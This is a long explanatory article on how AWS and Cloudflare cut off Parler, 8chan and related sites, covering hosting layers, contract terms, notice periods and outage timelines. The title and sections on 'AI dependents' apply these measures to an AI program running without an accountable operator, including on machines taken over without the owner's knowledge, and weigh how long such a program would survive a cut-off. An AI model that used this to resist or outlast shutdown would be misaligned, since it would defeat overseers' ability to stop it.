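# How hosting and cloud providers cut off Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms, and what this implies for an AI that depends on a host

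## What can a hosting provider switch off?

A website is a program on a computer that somebody has to house, power and connect, and most site owners pay other companies to do this. These companies, called infrastructure operators here, supply the servers, attack protection, domain names and network routes that a site or program needs to run or be reached. A dependent is a customer, site or program that stops working or becomes unreachable if an operator withdraws its service. That withdrawal is a cut-off, whatever the operator calls it.

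Providers have sometimes cut off customers over what they published or allowed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021. Cloudflare, which sells protection against online attacks, dropped the message board 8chan in 2019 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. All three sites found other suppliers and came back in some form. AI systems also often run on machines their makers do not own, so a provider could cut them off too. The dates of the three episodes can be used to measure how fast a cut-off comes and how long its effects last.

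### One page request

Suppose a customer types the address of an online watch shop into a browser. *How the web works*, an introduction on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes the steps: the browser looks up the numerical address of the shop's server, sends a request there, receives the page in small chunks called packets, and assembles them on the screen. Other companies also take part. In August 2017, just after his company Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer, Matthew Prince listed eleven kinds of participant, from the author of a text to the reader's browser, and said that any of them could regulate content (*Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*).

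When someone types a site's name, the browser first looks it up in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns the name into the IP address of a machine. The lookup depends on three kinds of company: a registrar such as GoDaddy, through which the owner holds the name; a registry such as Verisign, which runs an ending such as .com; and a DNS provider, which gives the browser the address. If any of them refuses service, the server keeps running with all its data in place, but visitors who type the name no longer reach it. The owner can register a new name but then has to make it known. In 2018 GoDaddy told the social network Gab, which had already lost hosts, to find another registrar. *Cloudflare, Kiwi Farms, and the challenges of deplatforming* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022) says a new host alone would not have solved Gab's problem, because users would still have had trouble finding the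 site by typing in a web address.

The IP address that a DNS lookup returns often belongs to a company other than the host. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker floods a server with fake traffic until it can no longer answer real visitors. A DDoS protection company routes a site's traffic through its own network, filters out the flood and passes the rest to the server. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* explains that this is why Cloudflare's address appears in the DNS records of millions of sites that only pass their traffic through it. If such a company stops serving a site, requests to the company's address fail or meet a refusal page until the site's owner points the domain name at the server itself or at another protection company. One company may also supply several layers. Cloudflare, for example, stopped filtering the neo-Nazi site's traffic and stopped answering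 DNS queries for it in the same decision.

From there the packets cross networks that belong to other companies. Transit providers carry traffic between networks. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a study of the Kiwi Farms case, puts the number of the largest, known as Tier 1, at only about 15 worldwide. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. A neighbour can reject the announcement, or accept the traffic and discard it. Either way, the shop loses the customers whose packets would have crossed that network but keeps those who have another route.

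A transit provider can put this pressure on sites that are not its customers. The digital-rights group EFF reported in August 2023 that Hurricane Electric, a Tier 1 network, appeared to be partly denying service to a direct customer in order to disrupt a site several steps further away, with which it had no contract. Hurricane based this on its acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that limit how customers may use a service, which it interpreted as requiring customers to police their own customers too. EFF had trouble confirming the details because Hurricane did not answer its questions.

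The hosting provider runs the server that holds the shop's software, catalogue and order records. If the provider withdraws, all of that stops or disappears from view. In *Bad Gateway*, a study of four extremist websites for the Anti-Defamation League, Squire writes that a site's content disappears when it loses its host. Hosts themselves need networks, IP addresses and domain names, as a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out, so a company that supplies these can cut off a host along with everyone on it.

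### Losing the host and losing the protection

To a customer, a shop without a host looks the same as a shop under attack, because the page fails to load in both cases, but the owner's position is quite different. When a host withdraws, the shop's software stops running, and the owner needs new machines, a copy of the software and a copy of the data to bring it back. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, a post from August 2022, Prince and Starzak say that disabling content on Cloudflare's own hosting products takes it offline, at least until someone republishes it elsewhere. When a provider of protection against attacks withdraws, the software keeps running but is exposed. Whether the site then goes down depends on whether anybody attacks it, and a watch shop that nobody attacks might notice only slower pages.

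Cloudflare long used this difference to argue for leaving customers alone, since terminating a customer at its layer would not remove the content. Prince conceded in 2017 that this argument was getting weaker, because attacks had grown so large that a site without a big network in front of it would go offline as soon as it upset anyone. The first demands that Cloudflare drop the Daily Stormer had come from hackers who wanted the company out of the way so that they could attack the site. A hated site that loses protection can therefore go offline just as if it had lost its host, though only after a third party illegally attacks it. Recovery is still easier than after losing a host, because the owner has a working server and all the data and only needs to find another company to filter the traffic.

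Hosts can also act more narrowly, for instance by disabling a single file. Most infrastructure services lack that option, as the campaign site Protect the Stack stresses. If a network blocks traffic to the address of a shop that sells some fake watches, customers can't reach the listings for its genuine watches either. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the EU's Digital Services Act similarly distinguish hosting from caching and from merely carrying data. Cloudflare cites this distinction to defend its own reluctance to act, and the argument suits its business because its customers mostly buy security rather than hosting.

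### Suspension, termination, blocking and blackholing

Suspension stops a service while the account and the contract continue. The June 2026 version of AWS's customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for several reasons, including use that poses a security risk, could expose AWS or a third party to liability, or could be fraudulent. The notice may arrive at the moment the service stops.

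AWS may terminate the contract for any reason if it gives at least 30 days' warning. The customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its data, provided it has paid its bills. AWS may also terminate immediately if the problem that led to a suspension cannot be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days. In those cases, the customer has no guaranteed time under the agreement to retrieve its data. The customer is always responsible for keeping its own backups.

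An operator that relays requests between visitors and a site can block the site by refusing to pass them on. Cloudflare did this to Kiwi Farms. According to Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), visitors to any of the forum's addresses that used Cloudflare's services saw a Cloudflare page instead. The company added that it had never hosted the forum and that the forum might well return through other providers.

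Networks can cut off a site by discarding traffic bound for it, usually without showing visitors a page that says who did it or why. Engineers call this blackholing, and it began as a defence. A flood of traffic aimed at one address can clog the links that its neighbours use, so the network under attack asks adjoining networks to discard everything bound for that address. The address stays unreachable, but its neighbours recover. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes a common label for these requests, which can cover as little as a single address and which each operator is free to honour or ignore. A network that objects to a site can also blackhole it without being asked. Vu and colleagues list several Tier 1 providers among the networks that rejected or blackholed routes to Kiwi Farms.

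### Measuring a cut-off

Suppose that on 1 March a watchmaker writes to the shop's host to complain about counterfeits. On 19 March the host decides to drop the shop and tells the owner that service will end on 21 March. The owner spends the two days copying the catalogue and order records and looking for another host, and reopens on 26 March. In June, orders are still a tenth below their old level.

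Four quantities describe what happened:

- The tolerance period is the time between an operator's first knowledge of a problem and its decision to cut off: here 18 days.
- Notice is the time between telling the customer and ending the service: two days.
- Downtime is the time during which the dependent could not be used: five days.
- Lasting loss is what the dependent had not regained once it was back: the missing tenth of its orders.

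Longer notice reduces downtime. The invented shop took seven days to move after the host's message, and its old server ran for two of them, so it was offline for five. If an owner starts to move on receiving notice, downtime equals relocation time minus notice, and it falls to zero once the notice is as long as the move. When the registrar DreamHost stopped serving Kiwi Farms in July 2021, it allowed 14 days to find a replacement, and Vu and colleagues report no disruption to the forum. The shop's two days of notice are similar to the period in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026. Those terms give a customer two business days after notice to remove prohibited content before AWS may disable it, or suspend the service if it cannot disable the content alone. AWS may skip the warning if, for example, the content is illegal or threatens its services.

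Advance notice also seems to affect how quickly a site recovers. Squire found that sites took longer to regain their popularity after being cut off without warning. Her evidence comes from four sites and two public lists that rank domains by approximate traffic, so it is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size.

The tolerance period is the hardest quantity to measure from outside, because it starts when the operator learns of the problem. Prince and Starzak wrote that Cloudflare received thousands of calls a day to terminate security services over offensive content. An operator receiving that many may hold a complaint for years without anyone there considering it, so a fair measurement requires stating which event counts as knowledge.

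Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Interdependence in World Politics*, distinguish a country's sensitivity, which is its exposure to outside costs while its policies stay the same, from its vulnerability, which is its exposure after it has changed them to limit the damage. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but the one that can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost is less vulnerable. The same distinction applies to the shop's five days offline and the weaker sales that followed. For a dependent, the policy change is the move to another operator, so relocation time separates sensitivity from vulnerability. Sales lost before 26 March measure the shop's sensitivity, while the new host's higher price and the permanent loss of customers measure its vulnerability. A rival shop with the same host and turnover would be just as sensitive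 on the first day, but far more vulnerable if no other host would take it. Keohane and Nye make much the same point about American bauxite, arguing that a high share of imports is weak evidence of vulnerability unless one knows what substitutes would cost, "in time as well as money".

### Two kinds of AI dependent

A commercial AI service resembles the shop. An accountable company runs it, and customers send it questions or tasks over the internet. The trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a large model needs many accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the arithmetic involved. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers often rent data centres full of these chips because they cost so much to build, although some firms run their own or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud provider. A host that wanted to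 drop such a customer could invoke a contract and send notice to an employee, and the company's lawyers could dispute the decision. The company could also keep a copy of the weights elsewhere.

An AI program may also run with no accountable operator. Someone may have rented the servers under a false name or abandoned them, or the program may be using machines without their owner's knowledge. Heim and colleagues consider a similar case when they suggest that a cloud provider could disable an uncontrollable AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They describe this as a possible use of a provider's power and report no actual incident.

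Contracts don't fit this second situation well. An AWS account requires a valid email address and a means of payment, and the account holder is responsible for everything that happens under it, authorised or not. A warning therefore goes to the account holder. If that is a business whose servers the program has taken over, the business wants the program gone, and the two days' notice that helped the watch shop would help the program only if it could read the business's email. For a program without customers, downtime means the time when no copy is running.

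Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms had known owners who wanted their sites back. Their histories show how long providers waited before cutting them off and how long the sites took to return. Those times may not be a good guide for an AI that depends on a host, whether or not a company is answerable for it.

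## How did Amazon remove Parler, and how did Parler return?

Parler opened in 2018 as an alternative to Twitter with few rules about what users could post, and it began renting its servers from AWS that June. After the US presidential election of November 2020, its membership rose from 4.5 million to 10 million in one week, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. AWS began receiving complaints about violent posts on Parler that same month.

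### The warnings

On 17 November 2020 Amazon Web Services (AWS) sent Parler two posts that threatened violence and asked whether such posts broke Parler's own rules. Two days later Parler replied that it had passed one of them to its "regular contact for investigation". Over the next seven weeks AWS reported more than 100 more posts, including calls to form militias and to assassinate politicians and journalists. This account comes from AWS's *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), the brief it filed after Parler sued.

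Parler's chief policy officer described milder correspondence with AWS. In *Declaration of Amy Peikoff*, Peikoff (2021) swore that AWS emailed occasionally, stopped on 19 December and resumed only on 8 January, and that it never accused Parler in those emails of breaking its contract. The emails attached to her statement partly support her account. In mid-December an AWS account manager wrote, about abuse reports, that he was "definitely in this journey with you". On 6 January AWS forwarded a general complaint without examples, and the next day it told her to consider the matter resolved.

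AWS was also trying to sell Parler more. *Declaration of John Matze, Jr* (Matze, 2021), the sworn statement of Parler's chief executive, describes a September offer of start-up finance, a November meeting about moving Parler to Amazon's own database, and another sales pitch in December. Both sides' accounts may be accurate, since a company as large as AWS can have one team selling to a customer while another collects complaints about it.

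On Wednesday 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, and five people died. Twitter banned Trump on Friday the 8th. People rushed to Parler, expecting him to join, and the service went down for about seven hours. Parler's backlog of user reports about posts that might incite violence or break other rules grew to about 26,000. On Friday AWS sent Parler new examples of such posts and spoke to its executives by phone, and the two sides spoke again on Saturday morning. The executives proposed having volunteers search for violent posts.

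The app stores dropped Parler at the same time. On Friday, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to deal with the planning of illegal activity on its network, and on Saturday afternoon Apple removed the app, BuzzFeed News reported. Google had also suspended the app.

### The letter of 9 January

AWS sent Peikoff its letter on Saturday 9 January. The full text is in Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), which AWS sent to two Republican lawmakers that April. AWS wrote that it had reported 98 posts that clearly encouraged violence, that such posts were increasing, and that Parler had still not taken down many of them. It conceded that Parler removed some posts on request, "but not always with urgency". It dismissed the plan to use volunteers as too weak for the volume, and cited the Capitol riot as a reason to expect more violence. AWS said it would therefore suspend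 the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 10 January, and promised to preserve Parler's data and help with the move.

The letter mentions a call "this morning", and Matze was already responding to news of it on Saturday evening, so Parler had between 28 and 36 hours' notice. Parler (2021) put it at "just over 24 hours" in its reply brief.

AWS tolerated the posts for 53 days, from the first two on 17 November to the letter. Matze's count would be much longer, because he says AWS knew from the beginning of the contract that Parler moderated posts only after users reported them. AWS had the complaints for weeks and acted three days after the riot, when the danger they described had become concrete, with the presidential inauguration eleven days away and users threatening more violence. *Amazon's other reason for booting Parler* (Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch, 2021) reported that two Amazon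 executives had told the court about Parler users' threats against the company's delivery drivers, facilities and executives. Amazon employees had also called publicly for a ban.

Accounts also differ on who decided. AWS told Congress that the decision followed its Trust & Safety team's ordinary review and that the company's leadership had not made the decision outside that process. A person familiar with earlier cases told Bloomberg, in a report carried by TechCentral, that decisions of this kind always involved AWS's chief executive, then Andy Jassy. Both accounts can be true if the ordinary process includes the chief executive.

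On Sunday afternoon Peikoff asked AWS to reconsider. She wrote that Parler would turn on software that evening to hold back posts likely to incite violence until human reviewers had cleared them. She later swore that reviewers had worked through all but about 1,000 of the 26,000 reports by the end of the day. AWS agreed to talk, but according to Matze, its staff said on the call that night that the decision to cut Parler off was final.

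### Five weeks offline

Parler went offline overnight on 10 to 11 January, and its website could not be reached for most of a week. VICE reported that parler.com began showing a single page with a greeting from Matze over the weekend of 16 and 17 January. Visitors could read messages from him and a few supporters but could not log in or post.

Parler's static page reached visitors through DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned company. *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time* (Lanxon and Thomson, 2021) called DDoS-Guard Parler's new host, while *Right-wing friendly Parler announces re-launch* (Associated Press, 2021) described its service as protection against denial-of-service attacks. The difference hardly matters for one static page, which almost any server can hold. A social network with millions of accounts needs far more, and DDoS-Guard never ran the working network.

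On 21 January Krebs on Security (2021) reported that DDoS-Guard was about to lose more than two-thirds of the internet addresses it leased to clients, including those Parler was using. Ron Guilmette, a researcher who had made it his personal mission to get far-right groups removed from the internet, had brought this about. The Associated Press wrote that Parler's arrangement with DDoS-Guard ended after revelations that the provider had also served forums popular with credit card thieves.

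The network itself reopened on Monday 15 February on servers run by SkySilk, a small cloud company in the Los Angeles area. SkySilk's chief executive confirmed this to NPR, in a report carried by WHYY. Parler had been down for 35 days, if the partial relaunch counts as the end of the outage. The home page still showed a notice about technical difficulties, and users had to log in through a variant of the address. Pages loaded very slowly, and the iPhone app returned a network error. New users had to wait until the following week, so the outage lasted at least 42 days for anyone without an account.

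Old accounts came back, but old posts apparently did not, according to The Space Coast Rocket's *Parler is back online; here's how*. AWS had promised to preserve the data, but on 13 January Matze swore that Parler could not reach it. AWS later told Congress that it had suspended only the services that made the site public and had left Parler's other services running. Some of the missing posts survived because a researcher had built a database of posts made since 6 January, as Vincent (2021) noted in *Parler goes offline after Amazon drops AWS support*.

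### Why a 12-hour move took 35 days

On the evening of the letter, Matze told users to expect less than 12 hours of downtime, but it lasted about 35 days. He was confident because Parler had never relied on Amazon's proprietary systems and many companies were competing for its business. In another post that evening, he allowed for up to a week to "rebuild from scratch". By Sunday he was telling Fox News that every vendor had refused, and a week later he promised a return before the end of January. In its lawsuit, filed on 11 January, Parler said it was finished without AWS. Keys compares several of these statements in *Parler sues Amazon, can't keep story straight on future of company*. Matze had reason to sound confident to users and desperate to a judge, so his forecasts are weak evidence, though the vendors' refusals are better documented.

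Parler told the court that it had approached at least six very large providers and that all had turned it down. It needed a provider of roughly that size because it had over 15 million accounts and, by Matze's count, about a million app downloads a day. BuzzFeed News's sources put its AWS bill at more than $300,000 a month. A new host needed enough spare capacity at short notice and had to be willing to take the publicity. The host Parler eventually found was so small that Guilmette doubted it could defend the site against attacks.

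Parler had a fallback. According to notes of a call with AWS on 15 December, it planned to switch to a separate data centre, SuperNAP, in an emergency, and a second cluster for testing was still under construction. The notes give the volume of abuse complaints as the reason for moving part of the work off Amazon in the long run, so Parler had seen the risk and started to prepare nearly four weeks before the letter. Matze says that attackers then struck the backup data centres. When AWS shut down the servers, it left its DNS service, Route 53, running for some hours, which directed traffic to the backups. Matze argued that the attacks frightened off other data centres, but only his statement supports this. He also presumed that closing Route 53 stopped the attackers.

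The software was also harder to move than Matze had claimed. After the judge ruled against Parler, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler* reported that Matze now said the site had depended heavily on Amazon engineering. This doesn't quite contradict his earlier boast, because software can avoid Amazon's proprietary database and still take weeks to set up elsewhere if the team has only run it at full size on Amazon's machines.

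Hosting was only one of the services Parler bought. In his declaration Matze listed the suppliers that left after AWS did:

- ScyllaDB, which supplied and supported its database software, gave 30 days' notice.
- Slack, the messaging service through which Parler coordinated almost 600 volunteer and paid moderators, cancelled at once.
- Stripe, which processed card payments, ended its agreement. Matze expected that connecting a replacement would take weeks.
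- American Express, the analytics service Flurry and a public relations firm also withdrew.

Epik kept Parler's domain name registered but declined to host the site. Losing Slack made it harder for Parler to moderate posts just when a prospective host would want proof that it did.

Matze blamed the suppliers' departures on AWS's publicity, and several suppliers did refer to AWS's accusations. On Fox News he also said that vendors would not work with Parler if Apple and Google did not approve of it. AWS, Apple and Google acted within about a day of one another, so nobody can say how many suppliers would have stayed if only AWS had withdrawn. AWS told Congress that it had not communicated with Apple or Google about Parler. Parler had told Android users to install the app from its website and iPhone users to open the site in a browser instead of using the app stores, but neither option worked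 once the website was gone.

During the outage, Parler's board, which the conservative donor Rebekah Mercer controlled, fired Matze on 29 January. He said he had told her that Parler should consider barring domestic terrorists and white supremacists. The relaunched site, under an interim chief executive, still had stricter rules than before. It promised to use an algorithm and human reviewers to remove incitement, and SkySilk's chief executive praised the new guidelines. Parler probably needed the new rules to find a host, though SkySilk would not disclose its terms.

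### Parler v. AWS

Parler sued in federal court in Seattle on 11 January, hours after the site went down, and asked for an emergency order to restore it. Parler had not certified that it had tried to notify AWS, as the rules require, so Judge Barbara Rothstein first ordered it to do so. AWS answered on the 12th, Parler replied on the 13th, and she heard both sides by video on the 14th. A week later, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington denied the request (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021).

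Parler made three claims. The first was that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a competitor of Parler's and a much larger AWS customer, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. As evidence, Parler cited the timing and violent posts on Twitter that it said AWS had ignored. Rothstein called the evidence "dwindlingly slight". A conspiracy requires an agreement, but Parler had no evidence that the two companies had even discussed one, and an AWS executive had sworn that, to the executive's knowledge, they had not. The comparison with Twitter also failed because AWS had signed a contract in December to serve Twitter's feed but had not started, so it had no Twitter posts to take down.

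The second claim, breach of contract, depended on two neighbouring clauses. Clause 7.2(b)(i) let either side terminate for a serious breach that the other had not fixed within 30 days of notice. Parler said it had received about one day. AWS replied it had only suspended the account. Parler called this a fiction because the contract provided for temporary suspension, whereas AWS had offered to help move all the data out and had said by telephone that nothing could restore the service.

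Rothstein did not need to decide whether AWS had suspended or terminated Parler's service, because AWS could do either immediately if Parler was in breach. Clause 6 let AWS suspend a customer immediately for a breach, and clause 7.2(b)(ii) let it terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend under clause 6. The acceptable-use policy was part of the contract, and Parler did not deny that posts on its site had violated the policy. The 30 days that Parler relied on therefore did not bind AWS.

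The third claim was that AWS had wrongfully interfered with Parler's business relationships. It failed along with the other two, because under Washington law a company that exercises its contractual rights in good faith does not interfere improperly.

A court can also order temporary relief on a weaker case if the applicant would suffer much more than the other side. Rothstein accepted that the harm to Parler might be irreparable but did not decide whether it was, and she noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of it. She weighed that harm against AWS's interest in keeping its servers from being used to promote violence. Ruling two weeks after the riot, she also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host posts promoting violence.

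On 2 March Parler withdrew the federal suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. The suit ended without a judgment on whether AWS had broken the contract. The same day, Parler sued AWS and Amazon.com in a Washington state court. The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court* lists defamation and breach of contract among the new claims. Government Technology's *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon* pointed out that the relaunch had by then weakened the original argument that AWS had destroyed the business. Amazon moved the new case to federal court on 3 March, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services*. The Chronicle reported that Rothstein later sent it back to the state court in a sealed order.

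### How far the ruling goes

Rothstein's order is a prediction about who would win, made ten days after the complaint and before either side had to hand over internal documents. She expressly said that she was not dismissing the claims. Her contract reasoning also depends on Parler not disputing that it had breached the acceptable-use policy. A customer that could show it had followed the policy would have a much better claim to the 30 days.

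Few customers that host other people's posts could show that. AWS's policy then banned content that was "otherwise objectionable", and a network with millions of users will always contain some. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, Venkat Balasubramani found it unfair that a notice clause could be overridden so easily, and thought current events and public relations had obviously influenced AWS. He still considered a contract claim against a host nearly hopeless, because every hosting agreement reserves similar rights. His co-author Eric Goldman was less sympathetic. He wrote that such terms are standard, that AWS's own network suppliers may impose them on AWS, and that Parler had chosen to depend on a single supplier for an essential service.

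The order left several larger questions open. Parler did not invoke the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not private companies. AWS had argued that Section 230, the US law that protects online services when they remove objectionable material in good faith, barred the antitrust and interference claims, but Rothstein never mentioned the argument. In *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*, Public Citizen welcomed this omission, since a broad reading of Section 230 could protect a company that removed content in order to hurt a competitor. The order also leaves room for an antitrust claim by a customer with real evidence of collusion.

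For anything that depends on a host to stay online, timing may matter more than any of these points. Even this unusually quick decision came ten days after Amazon cut off Parler's servers, and a customer that wins damages years later has still been offline in the meantime.

Parler relaunched about 36 days after the letter. If it had worked at the same pace with the old site still running, 30 days' notice would have cut the outage to about six days. The outage could have been shorter or longer than that, because AWS's engineers might have made the move easier, but the app bans and the loss of other suppliers would still have slowed it.

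AWS rarely gives such notice in practice, because it prefers suspension to termination. It told Congress that it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017, because its practice was to suspend whatever made the content public. In 2020, excluding spam, malware and phishing, it acted against content or resources in about 75 accounts, out of millions of customers. AWS suspended Parler, so a count of terminations would not include it. The 2026 customer agreement gives a suspended customer somewhat more protection against immediate termination than Parler's contract did, but suspension still takes a website offline.

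### What Parler lost and what became of it

Parler's income came from advertising, and the outage stopped all of it. Parler also lost momentum. On the Saturday of Amazon's letter, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and its executives hoped that Trump would join, but he never opened an account. It is harder to tell how many users Parler lost, because the total it claimed rose while nobody could log in, from over 15 million accounts when it went offline to 20 million users when it came back. These figures evidently reflect registrations or publicity, so they don't show how many users returned.

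Parler took much longer to return to the app stores than to find a new host. Apple readmitted the app in May 2021, after four months, and Google in September 2022, after twenty. That September, Parler's owners formed a parent company, Parlement Technologies, and bought Dynascale, a hosting company with data centres in California. They could now host the site themselves and sell hosting to other customers who feared being cut off.

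Parler's audience did not return after the company acquired its own servers. By then Trump had his own network, Truth Social, and in October 2022 Elon Musk bought Twitter and began to readmit banned users, which removed much of Parler's reason to exist. The rapper Ye agreed to buy Parler that month, but the deal collapsed within weeks. In April 2023 the media company Starboard bought it and immediately took it offline, saying that a Twitter clone for conservatives was no longer a viable business. It is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from the five weeks offline in 2021 and how much from the new competition. Parler changed owners again in late 2023, and the new owners reopened it in 2024.

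## How did Cloudflare drop 8chan, and where did the site go?

Cloudflare first cut off a customer over content in August 2017, when it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site run by Andrew Anglin. The site soon came back online, so when Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, dropped 8chan two years later, he expected it to return quickly too.

### The Daily Stormer in 2017

After a white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, the Daily Stormer mocked Heather Heyer, who had died during the protests there. GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Google and Tucows then refused to register its domain name. Cloudflare terminated the site's account on 16 August.

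Prince gave the public and his staff different explanations for the decision. In public, he wrote that the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes his email to staff, in which he called the people behind the site "assholes" and said he had had enough. He did not cite a broken rule in either explanation, and Cloudflare didn't need one because its terms let it drop any customer at its sole discretion.

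This freedom made Prince uneasy. He told staff that law enforcement, not the chief executives of internet companies, should police content, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by CircleID (2017). In his public post, he argued for due process, meaning that people who use a system should be able to know its rules in advance. His own decision hardly met that standard. He also thought the decision would make government pressure harder to resist. Since 2013, Cloudflare's transparency reports had stated that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, and the company now had to debate whether to delete that sentence.

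BitMitigate, a small protection company that Nicholas Lim had founded that year in Vancouver, Washington, took on the Daily Stormer before the end of August, so the site was without protection for 15 days at most. The site had much more trouble keeping a domain name. According to Squire, after losing .com it went through seven other domain endings before settling on .red in late November, and it kept .red for only about two months. By late November, its ranking on one of her two traffic lists was a quarter or less of its former level.

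### Three manifestos and a reversal

8chan was a message board where anyone could post anonymously or create their own board. Fredrick Brennan, a programmer, started it in 2013. Jim Watkins, an American living in the Philippines, later took it over and ran it with his son Ron. The only site-wide rule banned content that was illegal in the United States, and volunteers enforced it.

In 2019 three gunmen posted manifestos or open letters on 8chan around the time of their attacks. On 15 March a man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. On 27 April another killed one person at a synagogue in Poway, California. On 3 August a third killed at least 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Watkins (2019), in *Personal Statement from James Watkins to Committee on Homeland Security*, said that 8chan had deleted the Christchurch thread after 2 hours and 49 minutes, the Poway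 thread after 12 minutes and the El Paso thread after 45 minutes. Brennan, by then a fierce critic of the site, passed on a claim that nobody had deleted the Christchurch post. Newman (2019), in *Cloudflare Ditches 8chan. What Happens Now?*, reports that the El Paso gunman appears to have posted about 20 minutes before he opened fire. On Watkins's figures, the thread would have stayed up for about 25 minutes after the shooting began.

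Cloudflare kept 8chan as a customer after the Christchurch and Poway shootings. It very probably knew of the site's connection to them, since by Prince's account it had been helping to monitor potential hate sites on its network since 2017 and reporting signs of violence to law enforcement. If it knew from Christchurch onward, it tolerated the site for 142 days. In the El Paso case, it ended service less than 39 hours after the gunman's post, according to Watkins's log.

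For most of that time Cloudflare defended 8chan. On Sunday 4 August its general counsel, Douglas Kramer, told CNN Business that the company should not have the power to decide alone what stays on the internet (*US company helping keep 8chan online has no plans to stop working*). Prince told the Guardian that continuing to serve 8chan was a "moral obligation". HuffPost reported that he reversed himself less than 24 hours later, shortly after The New York Times published a front-page interview in which Brennan called for the site to close. Cloudflare was also planning to go public later that year (Savov, 2019, *Cesspool of Hate*). The timing fits pressure from the press and from investors equally well, and Prince admitted that dropping 8chan "takes heat off of us".

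Prince gave a new official reason in *Terminating Service for 8Chan*. He wrote that Cloudflare would tolerate reprehensible content but not platforms that had directly inspired tragedies and were "lawless by design". He accepted that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. His reason is closer to a rule than anything he offered in 2017, but it doesn't explain why Cloudflare acted in August rather than March. 8chan's moderation was no stricter in March, and the Christchurch killer had already used the site. By August there had been two more attacks, and far more people were asking Cloudflare about its role.

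Cloudflare sent its notice on Sunday evening and ended the service at midnight Pacific time. 8chan had no chance to appeal and at most a few hours' notice, compared with more than a day for Parler.

### Back for one morning

Prince predicted that the cut-off would achieve little. He recalled that the Daily Stormer had been down only briefly before a competitor took it on, and added, "I have little doubt we'll see the same happen with 8chan." 8chan's administrators also expected a short outage. CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For ‘Cesspool Of Hate’ 8Chan After El Paso Shooting* reprints a tweet in which they warned users of some downtime over the next 24 to 48 hours. The outage also affected their email, and they said this might slow their answers to police.

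Ron Watkins announced on Sunday that 8chan would move to BitMitigate, the company that had rescued the Daily Stormer, and by early Monday the site was at least partly back. But BitMitigate, which the registrar Epik had bought in February, ran on servers rented from Voxility. Later that morning Voxility cut off Epik and BitMitigate entirely and said it would not take them back under any circumstances. 8chan went down again before noon, along with BitMitigate's own website, according to *BitMitigate becomes new security provider for 8chan* (Macuk, 2019). OPB reported that the Daily Stormer was also down that afternoon.

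Prince's forecast had left out the competitor's supplier, Voxility. The company told Macuk that it had learned only about three weeks earlier that Epik was serving the Daily Stormer, and had then blocked only the addresses connected with that site. With 8chan in the headlines, Voxility dropped Epik entirely.

In a press release reproduced in OnlineDomain's *Epik decided not to host 8chan* (2019), Epik gave a different account of that Monday. It said it had accepted 8chan's domain names but had not yet decided whether to protect the site, and that its supplier had reacted to 8chan's announcement. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that 8chan was already running through BitMitigate. On Monday Epik's chief executive still presented the company as a neutral provider that would resist political pressure. On Wednesday 7 August Epik refused to protect 8chan because it doubted that the site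 could enforce its own rules. Epik's engineers had only just got BitMitigate working again for its other customers, so fear of losing another supplier probably also influenced the decision.

### The 89 days

8chan was offline for 89 days, from 5 August to 2 November 2019, apart from that Monday morning and a few short reappearances. Parler was offline for only 35 days, although it had lost more and had to rebuild a large network on new machines. Watkins still had 8chan's servers, and in October he drove them to another site in a van, but he lacked a company that would connect them to the public internet and protect them from attacks.

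Watkins denied that this was the reason. On 14 August, the House Homeland Security Committee announced that it had subpoenaed him to testify (*Rogers, Thompson Announce Subpoena of 8chan Owner Watkins*, 2019), and he did so behind closed doors on 5 September. In his written statement, he described 8chan as "offline voluntarily" and said it would return only once it had better tools against illegal content, including a way to make boards read-only in an emergency. But in the same statement he referred to a "disruption of service" and complained that the outage had silenced his users. Newcomb (2019), in *8chan Tells Congress It’s ‘Voluntarily’ Offline*, reported his claim alongside the fact that several infrastructure companies had refused to serve the site.

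The outage can be divided by what Watkins was visibly trying to do:

| Period in 2019 | Days | Who kept 8chan offline? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 7 August | 2 | Operators: Cloudflare, Voxility and then Epik withdrew or refused |
| 7 August to 17 October | 71 | Disputed: Watkins called it his choice |
| 17 October to 2 November | 16 | Operators: Watkins tried to relaunch, and providers dropped him |

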